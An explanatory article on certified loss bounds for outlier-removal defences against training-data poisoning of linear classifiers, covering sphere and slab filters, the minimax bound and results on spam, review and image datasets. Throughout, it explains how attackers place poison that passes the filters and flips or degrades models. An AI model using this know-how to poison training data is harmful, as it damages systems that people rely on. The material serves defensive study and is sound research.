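# Loss bounds for outlier-removal defenses against data poisoning, and filters fitted to poisoned data

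## Poisoned training data, outlier filters and loss bounds

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. Spam filters are a familiar target. They are trained on messages that people have labelled, and on a large email service many of those labels come from users who press "report spam" or "not spam". Anyone can open an account and do this. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes spammers who reported huge volumes of their own spam as legitimate to shift the decision boundary of Gmail's filter. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

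Poisoning can also have the opposite effect and make a filter keep legitimate mail out of the inbox. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues devised an attack using messages that contain an entire English dictionary. When the recipient's filter is trained on these messages as spam, it gives high spam scores to ordinary words, which legitimate mail also contains. The attacker only needs some of the messages to end up in the training set.

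An obvious defence against data poisoning is to delete unusual-looking examples before training. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) computed an approximate upper limit on the harm an attacker could still do despite this defence, even with attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### The attacker and the defender

Steinhardt and colleagues set the problem up as a game with three steps.

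1. Nature supplies n labelled examples from the true distribution of the data. These are the clean data.
2. The attacker looks at the clean data and adds εn examples of their own, choosing both the contents and the labels. These are the poison.
3. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which points are which, filters it, trains a model on what remains, and then pays for the model's mistakes on new examples.

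The poison fraction ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. With 4,137 clean emails and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 124 messages, about 2.9% of the combined set. At ε = 0.3, poison makes up 23% of the combined set.

The share of poison within one class can be much larger than ε. If 30% of those 4,137 emails are spam (about 1,241 messages) and the attacker labels all 124 added messages as spam, poison makes up 9% of the messages labeled spam. This class share, written α, matters whenever a defender computes a statistic, such as an average, separately for each class.

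The attacker in this game can add points but cannot change existing ones. Online services take in new reviews, reports and messages all the time, but altering stored records would first require a break-in. The attacker aims to raise the average loss over all new examples. Security researchers call this an indiscriminate availability attack, and Steinhardt and colleagues liken it to a denial-of-service attack. A bound on average loss gives little assurance about a single message or sender, because a model can do well on average and still fail on one chosen case.

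The attacker knows the complete clean dataset, the filter and the training procedure. Few real attackers would know all of this. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, also assumed that the attacker knows the training data. They called the assumption generally unrealistic, but noted that a real attacker could collect a substitute dataset from the same source. The assumption also follows a rule of cryptography, dating back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Determined attackers can often reverse-engineer the details.

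Another reason to assume a fully informed attacker is that any limit on the damage they can do also holds for attackers who know less, since those attackers have no additional moves. The limit may be far above the damage a real spammer could do. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) also lets the attacker see the test set, the examples on which the defender's model will be scored.

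### Linear models and the hinge loss

Most of this work uses a linear support vector machine, or SVM. Each example is a list of numbers x, called features, with a label y that is either +1 or −1. For an email, each feature might record whether a particular word is present. Training produces a list of weights θ, one per feature. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the score ⟨θ,x⟩. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

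To choose θ, the training procedure minimises the hinge loss over the training examples:

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ,x⟩)

The product y⟨θ,x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right, and its size reflects how far the example is from the boundary. If the product is 2, the loss is zero. If it is 0.5, the prediction is still right, but the loss is 0.5 because the example is too close to the boundary. If it is −3, the prediction is wrong and the loss is 4. Training usually also includes regularisation, a limit or penalty on the size of the weights.

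The error rate (also called 0-1 error) is the fraction of predictions that are wrong, regardless of how wrong they are. A bound on the average hinge loss also bounds the error rate, because each wrong prediction has a hinge loss of at least 1. An average loss of 0.1, for example, means an error rate of at most 10%. But a high loss does not prove that many predictions are wrong. If 100 test messages have an average hinge loss of 0.5, every message may have y⟨θ,x⟩ = 0.5, in which case the model makes no errors. Or 99 messages may have zero loss and one may have a loss of 50, for an error rate of 1%.

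### What one distant point can do

SVMs are sensitive to outliers because the hinge loss has no maximum, according to *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014). The penalty grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary.

A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let there be n clean points, with those labelled +1 at x = 1 and those labelled −1 at x = −1. The model has a single weight θ, and any positive θ classifies everything correctly. Now the attacker adds one point at x = −R with the label +1. For θ between −1/R and 1 the total loss is

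n(1 − θ) + (1 + Rθ) = n + 1 + (R − n)θ

If R is larger than n, this total shrinks as θ falls to −1/R, where the loss on the added point reaches zero. Below that value, only the clean points add to the total, and their loss rises as θ falls. The total is therefore smallest at θ = −1/R. Because this weight is negative, the model gets all n clean points wrong. With a thousand clean points, one added point at −1,001 is enough to cause this.

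Steinhardt and colleagues claim that one poisoned point can "in some cases" change the model arbitrarily. The two works they cite support this claim, but neither covers quite the same situation. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, proved that a training set of one example is enough to give an SVM any decision boundary, or two examples if the model has a separate constant term. Their training set contains no clean data to counteract those examples. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, include clean data, but their attacker alters an existing point instead of adding one. They proved that for any class sizes there is some dataset on which altering one point makes the trained classifier get an entire class wrong. The result covers every linear classifier trained with a convex loss, including the hinge loss, but it applies to the worst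 dataset, not a typical one.

More recent theory supports the qualifier "in some cases". *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) studies SVMs that must separate the training data perfectly, with few examples and very many features. In that limit, all the outliers in one class act through a single effective distance, and misclassification begins only past a threshold. If both classes contain outliers, the two groups pull the boundary in opposite directions, and symmetric contamination does not move it.

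One remedy is to cap the hinge loss at 1, which limits how much any single point can contribute. The capped loss, called the "ramp loss", is not convex, so training can settle in a poor solution without any sign that a better one exists. The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues needs a convex loss, so they kept the hinge loss and removed outliers from the training data instead.

### Sphere and slab filters

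Removing suspicious training points with an automatic filter is called data sanitization. The literature on poisoning usually credits the term to *Casting out Demons* (2008), by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, though the same group had published a workshop paper titled *Data Sanitization* the year before. They worked on software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the software learns to treat that attack as normal. To prevent this, Cretu and colleagues cut the traffic into slices of three to five hours, trained a small model on each, and had the models vote on every packet. They removed a packet from the training data if too many models classified it as abnormal. The method relies on each attack appearing in only a few slices, and they acknowledged that a long-lasting attack would defeat it at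 a single site.

The filters in the 2017 work use geometry instead of time. Any filter can be described by its feasible set F, the set of all labelled points that it lets through. The defender trains only on the points of the combined data that lie in F, so the attacker's poison has no effect on the final training step if it lies outside F.

Both filters start from the class centroids. The centroid μ(y) is the mean feature vector of the class with label y, and μ(−y) is the centroid of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a point if it lies close enough to its own centroid:

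‖x − μ(y)‖ ≤ r(y)

The slab filter looks only at the direction that joins the two centroids, and keeps a point if it is not too far from its own centroid along that line:

|⟨x − μ(y), μ(y) − μ(−y)⟩| ≤ s(y)

The defender picks the thresholds r(y) and s(y) to discard a chosen share of the data. Steinhardt and colleagues give 30% as an example. Koh and colleagues, who call the sphere filter the L2 defense, discard 5% of each class.

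Suppose there are two features, with the positive centroid at (2, 0) and the negative one at (−2, 0). Set r = 3 and s = 4 for the positive class. The difference between the centroids is (4, 0), so the slab condition is 4·|x₁ − 2| ≤ 4, and x₁ must lie between 1 and 3.

- A point at (0, 0) with the label +1 is 2 units from its centroid and passes the sphere filter. It fails the slab filter, because 4·2 = 8 exceeds 4. It sits exactly halfway to the other class.
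- A point at (2, 5) with the label +1 fails the sphere filter at a distance of 5. It passes the slab filter, because it has not moved at all along the line between the centroids.

A defender can require points to pass both filters, since each rejects some points that the other accepts. The 2017 experiments do this, so their feasible set is the overlap of the two. The slab restricts points along only one direction, while the sphere restricts them in every direction, but only loosely when there are many features. If clean points typically stray by 1 unit in each of 100 independent directions, they usually lie about 10 units from the centroid, and a sphere wide enough to keep them also lets an attacker place a point 10 units away in a single direction.

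### Where the centroids come from

The formulas take the centroids as given. How the defender gets them divides filters into two kinds.

A fixed filter has a feasible set that does not depend on the poison, such as a rule that accepts only documents made up of words from an approved list. An oracle filter is a fixed filter built from the true distribution of the data, with the true centroids in the formulas above. No real defender has those, but researchers study oracle filters because they give a best case for the defender. If an attacker can get past a filter that uses the true centroids, the same kind of filter with estimated ones deserves little trust. The strongest guarantees in the 2017 work are for an oracle filter.

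A data-dependent filter is one that the defender fits to all the data received, clean and poisoned together. Any defender without a separate source of clean data has to use this kind of filter, and Koh and colleagues tested only filters of this kind. The formulas are the same, except that the average of the received points replaces the true centroid. Because the attacker supplied some of those points, the attacker has some influence over the filter's position.

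### Testing and certification

Researchers usually evaluate a defence by running known attacks against it. Suppose three attacks on a filtered dataset produce test losses of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20. The defender then knows that the worst possible loss is at least 0.20, but not how much higher it could be. Running more attacks can raise this lower bound but can't establish an upper bound.

The number of untried attacks is also enormous. If each email is represented by which of 5,166 words it contains, there are 2 to the power 5,166 possible emails, a number with more than 1,500 digits, and an attacker with a budget of 124 messages can choose any combination of them. Attack methods search this space with shortcuts, so a search may fail only because its shortcut was poor. Before 2017 researchers had proposed defences against particular attacks, but according to Steinhardt and colleagues, few of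 those defences had faced a determined attacker.

A certificate is a computed upper limit on the loss that holds whatever poison the attacker picks, as long as its stated assumptions are true. If the certificate for the same dataset were 0.25, the defender would know the worst case lies between 0.20 and 0.25, so a cleverer attack could gain very little. If it were 3, the defender would learn almost nothing, because a loose certificate does not show that a damaging attack exists. A good attack and a good certificate are therefore most useful together, and the 2017 method produces both in one computation. Its assumptions are that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean points that matter to the model.

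### The four datasets

Steinhardt and colleagues used four binary classification problems, and Koh and colleagues used the same four a year later, in 2018. The table shows the error rates reported in the 2018 paper for an SVM trained only on clean data.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training points (n) | Features (d) | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% |
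| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% |
| Enron | Spam and legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,166 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | Positive and negative film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |

The Enron feature count is the 2017 figure; Koh and colleagues give 5,116 for the same number of emails. The features of MNIST-1-7 are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. Dogfish's features are outputs of the Inception-v3 neural network and can take any value. In the two text datasets, the features stand for words and must be non-negative whole numbers, so the attacker has to find poison that both passes the filter and corresponds to a possible list of words.

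The ratio of examples to features also varies widely. MNIST-1-7 has more than sixteen training examples for every feature, while IMDB has more than three features for every example. Many of IMDB's features are words with little bearing on whether a review is favourable.

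## The upper bound when the filter is fixed in advance

A certificate has to bound the worst-case test loss, which is the highest average loss on new examples that any attack within the budget can cause. This loss is very hard to compute directly because the poison affects it only through the trained model, so an attacker has to train a new model to score each candidate set. Finding the worst attack is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another, and no efficient method solves such problems in general.

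Steinhardt and colleagues replaced the worst-case test loss with a quantity that is easier to compute and, under their assumptions, at least about as large. They began with a fixed filter, whose feasible set F stays the same whatever the attacker does.

### Three steps to the minimax loss

Let L_test(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on new examples, and L_clean(θ) its average loss on the n clean training points.

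Step (i) replaces L_test with L_clean because L_test cannot be computed before the test examples arrive. The two averages are close if the clean training set is large and the model is not too flexible.

Step (ii) adds the loss on the poison that passes the filter:

L_clean(θ) ≤ L_clean(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

The sum runs over the poisoned points in F. The inequality always holds because the hinge loss is never negative. Since the sum is divided by n, poison with an average loss of 5 adds 5ε to the total, or 0.15 at ε = 0.03.

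The defender's training procedure minimises the combined loss over clean and poisoned points because it cannot tell them apart, even though no defender wants a model that fits fake labels well. Before step (ii), the attacker tries to raise only the clean loss. Step (ii) adds the loss on the poison, so the attacker tries to raise the same combined loss that the defender minimises, and the bilevel problem becomes a two-player game. Koh and colleagues call this substitution the key insight of the 2017 paper.

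Step (iii) ignores the filter's effect on clean data. A real filter removes some honest points along with the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the defender trains on all n clean points plus whatever poison lies in F. The trained model is then the one that minimises the combined loss, and the worst case over all attacks is

M = max over P ⊆ F of min over θ of [ L_clean(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

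where P is a set of εn poisoned points and the sum runs over P. This is the minimax loss. The attacker gains nothing from poison outside F, which the filter deletes, and each additional point inside F can only raise the combined loss or leave it unchanged. For the same reason, a value of M computed for 3% poison also covers attackers who add 1%.

### Letting the attacker move second

In the definition of M the attacker moves first, by choosing P, and the learner responds with the best model for that data. Computing M would still mean searching through all possible sets of εn points. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore swap the order. The learner now commits to a model, and the attacker chooses the poison after seeing it. Moving second cannot hurt the attacker, so the value of the game stays the same or goes up:

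M ≤ min over θ of max over P ⊆ F of [ L_clean(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

The attacker's problem is now much simpler. For a given θ, the combined loss contains one term for each poisoned point, and no term depends on where the other points are. The attacker can therefore find the single feasible point with the highest loss and put all εn poisoned points there. The inner maximum becomes

U(θ) = L_clean(θ) + ε · max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

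and M is at most the smallest value of U(θ). On the Enron data at ε = 0.03, a search over sets of 124 emails has turned into a search for one email.

This simplification relies on the filter being fixed, so that placing 124 emails at one location does not change F. If the defender had computed the centroids from the received data, those emails would shift a centroid and change F, so the attacker would have to choose all the points jointly.

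U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every θ, including useless models. A model whose weights are all zero has a hinge loss of exactly 1 on every possible point, so U(0) = 1 + ε. The best certificate for the hinge loss is therefore never above 1 + ε, even without a filter. A certificate of 1 or more gives no information about the error rate, which could still be 100%.

Another natural choice of θ is the model trained on clean data alone. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this choice to bound the damage to linear classifiers that have no filter. Their bound is the clean loss plus ε times a term that grows with the width of the permitted region along the model's weight vector. A filter can lower the bound by making that region narrower. When Suya and colleagues added the sphere and slab filters to Enron,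 the ratio of class separation to width rose from 0.01 to 0.11. The best attacks at 3% poison then raised test error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters. They also point out that the clean model may not give the lowest bound, because a model with a slightly higher clean loss can give a lower one if the permitted region is narrower along its weight vector.

### A one-dimensional example

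A made-up case with one feature, which does not come from the 2017 paper, shows how U behaves. Suppose every clean point has yx = 1, so any positive weight θ classifies all of them correctly. Suppose also that the attacker can place poison only at yx = −b, where b is a positive number. Then

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + ε · max(0, 1 + bθ)

Between θ = −1/b and θ = 1, this equals 1 + ε + (εb − 1)θ. If εb is less than 1, the line slopes down and its lowest point is at θ = 1, where U = ε(1 + b). If εb is greater than 1, the line slopes up and its lowest point is at θ = −1/b, where U = 1 + 1/b. With ε = 0.03, the minimum moves from θ = 1 to θ = −1/b at b = 33.3.

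| b | Best θ | U | Part from clean points | Part from poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 50 | −0.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0 |

At b = 50 the model fits the poison with zero loss and gets every clean point wrong. At b = 10 the attack has no effect, even though the certificate is 0.33. The clean points push θ up towards 1 because their loss has a slope of 1, while the poison pushes it down with a slope of only εb = 0.3. The whole 0.33 is loss on the poison, which step (ii) added to the total. A defender who knew only the certificate would have to allow for an error rate of up to 33%, when the true worst case is zero.

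The value of 1.02 in the last row is too low for realistic filters. A filter that keeps the clean points must also let through poison at yx = 1, where a model with a negative weight has a high loss. If the attacker can place poison anywhere from yx = −50 to yx = 1, the minimum of U is 1 + ε = 1.03, at θ = 0. This bound is nearly exact, because an attacker who puts all the poison at yx = −34 makes the defender learn θ = −1/34, which gives a clean loss of about 1.029. The other two rows stay the same because −b is still the worst location for any positive θ.

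The threshold εb = 1 matches the earlier example of a single distant point, where ε = 1/n and the poison dominates once b exceeds n. A filter protects the model by limiting b.

The sudden switch can also happen when the clean points are spread out. Suya and colleagues derived the exact optimal attack for two equally common classes that follow bell curves of equal width, with a model whose single weight must be +1 or −1 and whose boundary can move. The attacker can place poison anywhere between −u and u. Under mild conditions, the best attack puts all of it at the two ends of this interval. Depending on u, ε and the separation of the classes, the poison either shifts the boundary somewhat or flips the sign of the weight. After a flip, a clean error rate of 2% becomes 98%. A wider interval makes a flip more likely, and well-separated classes make it harder.

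### Finding the worst feasible point

To evaluate U(θ), the defender must find the feasible point with the highest loss. For the hinge loss this is the point with the smallest value of y⟨θ,x⟩, the one furthest on the wrong side of the boundary. With the sphere and slab filters together, the problem for each label y is

minimise y⟨θ,x⟩ over x

subject to ‖x − μ(y)‖² ≤ r(y)² and |⟨x − μ(y), μ(y) − μ(−y)⟩| ≤ s(y)

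Steinhardt and colleagues call this a quadratic program because it contains a squared distance. The centroids and thresholds are constants here. The defender solves the problem once for y = +1 and once for y = −1, and keeps the solution with the higher loss. Standard software solves both cases quickly.

If the filter uses only the sphere, the attacker does the most damage by placing a point at distance r(y) from the centroid in the direction −yθ, where θ is the model's weight vector. The loss at that point is 1 − y⟨θ,μ(y)⟩ + r(y)‖θ‖ whenever that number is positive, so the worst loss grows with the radius of the sphere and the size of the weights.

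How much the slab adds depends on the model. The earlier two-feature example, with centroids at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), can illustrate this if its thresholds (r = 3 and s = 4) apply to both classes.

- For the model θ = (1, 0), which looks only along the line between the centroids, the worst positive point inside the sphere is (−1, 0), with a loss of 2. The slab excludes it. The worst remaining points have a first coordinate of 1 and a loss of 0.
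- For the tilted model θ = (0.6, 0.8), the worst loss is 2.8 with the sphere alone and about 2.66 with both filters. The attacker simply moves along the second coordinate, which the slab does not restrict.

Minimising U over θ therefore favours models that put little weight on directions the filter does not restrict. If every clean point in this example also has a loss of 0 under θ = (1, 0), then U is 0 for that model, and no attack can raise the combined loss above 0.

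For text, requiring whole-number word counts makes the exact problem much slower to solve. A defender can drop this requirement and still get a valid upper bound, since doing so only gives the attacker more options. The worst point may then contain half a word, which no real email could. More generally, the method works for any fixed feasible set over which the defender can find the highest loss efficiently, even one made up of separate pieces.

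### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the 2017 paper searches for a model with a low U(θ) and builds an attack along the way. Its inputs are the clean data, the feasible set, the poison fraction, a step size and a limit ρ on the length ‖θ‖ of the weight vector. It starts with all weights at zero and repeats four operations εn times:

1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model.
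2. Calculate U for the current model, and keep the result if it is the lowest so far.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and, with weight ε, on the point from operation 1. If the weights grow beyond ρ, scale them back.
4. Add the point to the attack.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the lowest value of U as the upper bound, U*, and the list of εn points as the candidate attack. On the Enron data at ε = 0.03, it runs for 124 rounds.

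In the one-dimensional example with b = 10, the search starts at θ = 0, where U = 1.03. The clean points push the weight up more strongly than the poison pushes it down, so U falls to 0.68 at θ = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.33 at θ = 1. If a step takes the weight past 1, the clean loss is zero and only the poison affects the next step, which moves the weight back down.

The search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, because U is a convex function of θ. The hinge loss is convex in θ for each point, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. U is therefore convex whatever the shape of F. The bound is still valid if the search stops early, since U is an upper bound on M at every model the search visits.

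### Proposition 1 and the gap between the bounds

The candidate attack gives a lower bound on M. The defender trains a model on the clean data plus the εn recorded points and measures the combined loss. M is the highest combined loss that any attack can reach, so it is at least as high as the measured loss.

This argument is simple, but it initially confused a reviewer when Steinhardt and colleagues submitted their paper to NIPS 2017. The reviewer doubted Proposition 1, the paper's main theorem, because the recorded points need not be the best possible attack. After Steinhardt and colleagues replied, the reviewer accepted that the theorem doesn't require them to be.

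Proposition 1 limits the gap between the two bounds using regret, a concept from online learning. In each round, an online learner chooses a model before receiving that round's loss function. Its regret is its total loss minus the lowest total loss that any single model would have had over the same rounds. If the learner's total loss over 100 rounds is 30 and the best single model's is 25, the regret is 5 and the average regret is 0.05 per round.

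The proposition states that

U* − (combined loss under the candidate attack) ≤ Regret(εn) / (εn)

The proof compares the two parts of the regret:

- In each round the loss is the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that round's poisoned point. The algorithm picks the worst feasible point for the current model, so the learner's loss is exactly U at that model. The average of these values cannot be lower than U*, which is the smallest of them.
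- The best single model in hindsight minimises the clean loss plus ε times the average loss on the εn recorded points. This is the same as the combined loss that the defender minimises when training on the clean data and the candidate attack.

The average regret is the first average minus the second, so it is at least as large as the gap.

Many online learning methods have an average regret that shrinks towards zero when the loss is convex. For Algorithm 1, Steinhardt and colleagues state that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn) with a suitable step size, so four times as many poisoned points halve the guaranteed gap. The gap often closes faster, when the limit ρ constrains the weights. The guarantee is weakest for small datasets and very small poison fractions, where the algorithm runs for only a few rounds.

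The same reviewer asked why the first εn points should make a good attack, given that the model is still far from its final position in the early rounds. In their later version of the attack, Koh and colleagues run the updates for a while before they start recording points.

Since the gap shrinks to zero, swapping the minimum and the maximum barely loosens the bound on a large dataset. The swap can matter more in other poisoning problems. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) derives an upper bound for attacks on learned indexes, database structures that use a regression to predict where a record is stored. It lists two reasons why this bound is loose, the same swap and the assumption that the attacker can use the same poisoned key more than once.

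A small gap means that the defender knows M accurately, but M can still be far from the real damage. In the one-dimensional example with b = 10, an attacker who puts all the poison at −10 produces a combined loss of exactly 0.33. This equals U*, so the gap is zero, even though the attack causes no loss on clean data.

### Step (i) and overfitting

An overfit model can have a low loss on the training data and a high loss on new examples. An attacker could try to cause this, and the certificate would stay low because it covers only the training loss. The risk is highest when each example has many features, because the model can then fit both the clean points and the poison.

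Steinhardt and colleagues propose regularisation as a remedy. They cite a 2009 theorem by Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, which covers all models with ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ at once. This matters because the attacker sees the clean data before choosing the poison, and can steer the defender towards whichever model generalises worst. If no example has a length ‖x‖ above R, then with probability 1 − δ the training loss and the test loss of every such model differ by at most

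ρR · ( √(4/n) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)) )

With δ = 0.05, the bracket is about 0.028 for MNIST-1-7 and about 0.076 for the smaller Dogfish dataset. The factor ρR is at least 1 for any model that can reach zero hinge loss on a point, and may be much larger. At ρR = 10, the allowance for MNIST-1-7 would be 0.28. Algorithm 1 does not add this allowance to U*, so U* is only an approximate bound on test loss.

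Regularisation can also raise the upper bound. A smaller ρ leaves fewer models to choose from, so the minimum of U can only rise or stay the same. If the weight in the one-dimensional example cannot exceed 0.5, the certificate for b = 10 rises from 0.33 to 0.68.

Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. They built attacks on the Enron data for one regularisation strength, then varied the strength the defender used from a tenth of that value to ten times it. Against the sphere filter, stronger regularisation generally led to higher test error. They suggest that a heavily regularised model has trouble fitting both the poison and the clean points, and so fits the clean points worse.

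Step (i) also requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the clean training data. Regularisation does not help if they don't.

### Step (ii) and poison that the model does not fit

Step (ii) keeps the bound valid but can make it much too high. The excess is the trained model's loss on the poison, so the step is tight only when the model fits the poison well. Koh and colleagues explain that this is a particular problem when the poison fraction is small. If no model fits both the clean data and the poison, training then minimizes the total loss by fitting the clean data and accepting a high loss on the few poisoned points.

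This also weakens the candidate attack. The algorithm looks for points that raise the combined loss, and may pick points that have little or no effect on the trained model. Koh and colleagues improved the attack by requiring the poison to be easy to fit for a model that does badly on test data. They left open whether the same idea could lower the upper bound.

Another option is to skip step (ii) and solve the original bilevel problem. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) did this for logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth convex loss, in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. Their attacker maximises the loss on the clean training data alone. The defender uses no filter, but every feature must lie between 0 and 1, and the poison labels are set in advance. They rewrote the problem so that the only difficult parts left are products of two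 bounded variables. A general-purpose solver can then compute an upper bound on the clean loss while it searches for better attacks.

Costa and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with at most 58 features and about 1,400 training points. Within an hour of computing, their reformulation gave much better upper bounds than the standard one. Proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult, but finding a damaging one was far easier. On a spam dataset, poison equal to 5% of the training set lowered mean accuracy by 26 percentage points. The 2017 method is somewhat less precise but can handle datasets with thousands of features.

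### Step (iii) and discarded clean points

The filters in the 2017 experiments set their thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so they discard a substantial share of honest examples. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that this has little effect as long as the filter does not remove points that matter to the model. They do not offer a correction for filters that remove such points.

Suppose the filter removes 5% of the clean emails, all of them from an unusual but legitimate mailing list. A model trained without them might have an average loss of 3 on that kind of email. This would add 0.15 to the overall loss, and the certificate would not include it. A defender could make step (iii) unnecessary by computing the bound using only the clean points that pass the filter, but the bound would then apply only to new examples that also pass.

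Unlike a filter fitted to the received data, a fixed filter gives the attacker no influence over which clean points are removed. Koh and colleagues also assume that the defender keeps all the clean points, and they acknowledge that this favours the defender. An attacker might place poison so that the filter removes especially useful clean points.

Suya and colleagues proved that a larger poison budget never lowers the highest test error an attacker can cause, provided the attacker is free to imitate any clean point. They note that a filter can break this condition by rejecting clean points as outliers. For linear models with the hinge loss, a second condition gives the same result without requiring the first.

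### Convex loss

The derivation of M assumes that the defender finds the model with the lowest combined loss. Standard training methods do this when the loss is convex, but when it is non-convex, as with a neural network, training may stop at a much worse model. M would still limit the combined loss of the best model, but the loss of the defender's model could be higher.

An attacker could exploit this by choosing poison that leads training to a bad solution. Steinhardt and colleagues say their upper bounds would then be invalid and offer no remedy, though they say the method might still produce useful attacks. Koh and colleagues add that a single poisoned point might trap training in a very bad local minimum, and that an attack on a neural network might work from one random starting point and fail from another.

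Proposition 1 also needs convexity, because the regret guarantees for online learning depend on it. Without those guarantees, U(θ) is still an upper bound on M, but the candidate attack may produce a loss far below that bound.

Later researchers avoided the problem by following the training procedure itself. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and Baader, 2024) calculates a region that contains every set of weights the model could reach under a given amount of poisoning. It encloses all the possible training updates in a larger set that is easier to handle, then bounds the worst performance of any model in the final region. The method applies to any learner trained with gradients. It works whether or not training finds the best model, because the region also contains the bad solutions that an attacker might steer training towards.

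## What the bound showed with a perfect filter, dataset by dataset

Steinhardt and colleagues first ran their algorithm against an oracle filter that combines the sphere and the slab, with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data. If each filter alone discards 30% of the clean points, the two together discard between 30% and 60%. This restricts the attacker much more than the 5% cut that Koh and colleagues used a year later. Because of step (iii), the defender in these calculations still trains on every clean point, however strict the filter is, so the experiments test the two filters under favourable conditions.

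### Digits and photographs

The oracle filter protected both image datasets well. At ε = 0.3, where the attacker adds about 3,900 images to MNIST-1-7 or 540 to Dogfish, the upper bound on the hinge loss stayed below 0.1 on both. A model with all weights at zero would give a bound of 1.3. The certified limits on the error rate were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the test error above 4%.

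The loss on the clean training data was also close to the upper bound, because the loss on the poison, which step (ii) adds, was almost zero except at small values of ε. Steinhardt and colleagues think any point that could pass the filter was easy to fit without making the rest of the model worse, and that the model fitted such points once there were enough of them to matter. The remaining difference between the 4% error and the certified limits probably arises because the hinge loss also penalises correct predictions close to the boundary.

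The algorithm put most of the poison near a single point on the edge of the feasible set, although it could have spread it over the whole set. On MNIST-1-7, all of the poison had the negative label. For simplicity, Steinhardt and colleagues did not require pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. The certificate still covers attackers who must submit valid images, but the attack itself may include images with pixel values outside that range.

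They compared this candidate attack with two simpler ones:

- The label-flip attack copies clean points, reverses their labels and keeps the copies that pass the filter. It was too weak. The earlier two-feature example suggests why. A negative point at (−2, 0) is 4 units from the positive centroid, so the filter deletes it once it has the label +1. The only copies that survive are those that already resemble the positive class.
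- The gradient attack, which follows the method of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, moves the poisoned points in small steps that raise the test loss. It seemed to get stuck at points where no small step helped, although better attacks existed elsewhere.

The candidate attack consistently caused the highest test loss, even though it is designed to raise the combined training loss, while the gradient attack is designed to raise test loss directly. A defender who had tried only the two simpler attacks would have overestimated the filter.

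### Emails and film reviews

Steinhardt and colleagues use the term "integrity constraints" for rules such as the requirement that word counts in Enron and IMDB be whole numbers. With these rules, finding the worst feasible point means solving an integer quadratic program.

They dropped the whole-number requirement for the upper bound, but the attack had to meet it. On Enron, they used a commercial solver, Gurobi, to find approximately the worst whole-number points. IMDB was too large even for an approximate solution, so they solved the problem without the requirement and randomly rounded the answer.

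Both text datasets were much easier to attack than the image datasets. On IMDB, 3% poison, or 750 reviews, raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to pass a filter that used the true centroids. The label-flip attack failed again, and the gradient attack does not work on whole-number features.

On text, the upper bound and the attack were fairly far apart. The bound may be too high because it allows fractions of words, and the attack may be weaker than the best one because neither the solver nor the rounding is sure to find the worst possible document. Proposition 1 does not limit this gap, since it requires the exact worst point in every round. Later attacks by Koh and colleagues reached 24% error on Enron and 29% on IMDB with the same share of poison. These results suggest that the first attacks could have done much more damage, although the later filters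 were also less strict.

Rounding weakens an attack by moving poisoned points farther from the centroid, where the filter is more likely to remove them. Suppose the best poisoned point has a value of 0.1 for some word. Random rounding turns this into 1 with probability 0.1 and into 0 otherwise. The average stays at 0.1, but rounding adds a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If 400 words have this value, the expected squared distance from the centroid grows by 36. A point that was 8 units from the centroid (a squared distance of 64) ends up about 10 units away, and a sphere with a radius of 9 would probably exclude it.

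Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for this by planning the attack inside a smaller sphere, so that the rounded points would still fall inside the filter's actual sphere. Koh and colleagues note that this reduces the attacker's options and generally makes the attack less effective. The 23% error on IMDB is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve.

### Room inside the filter

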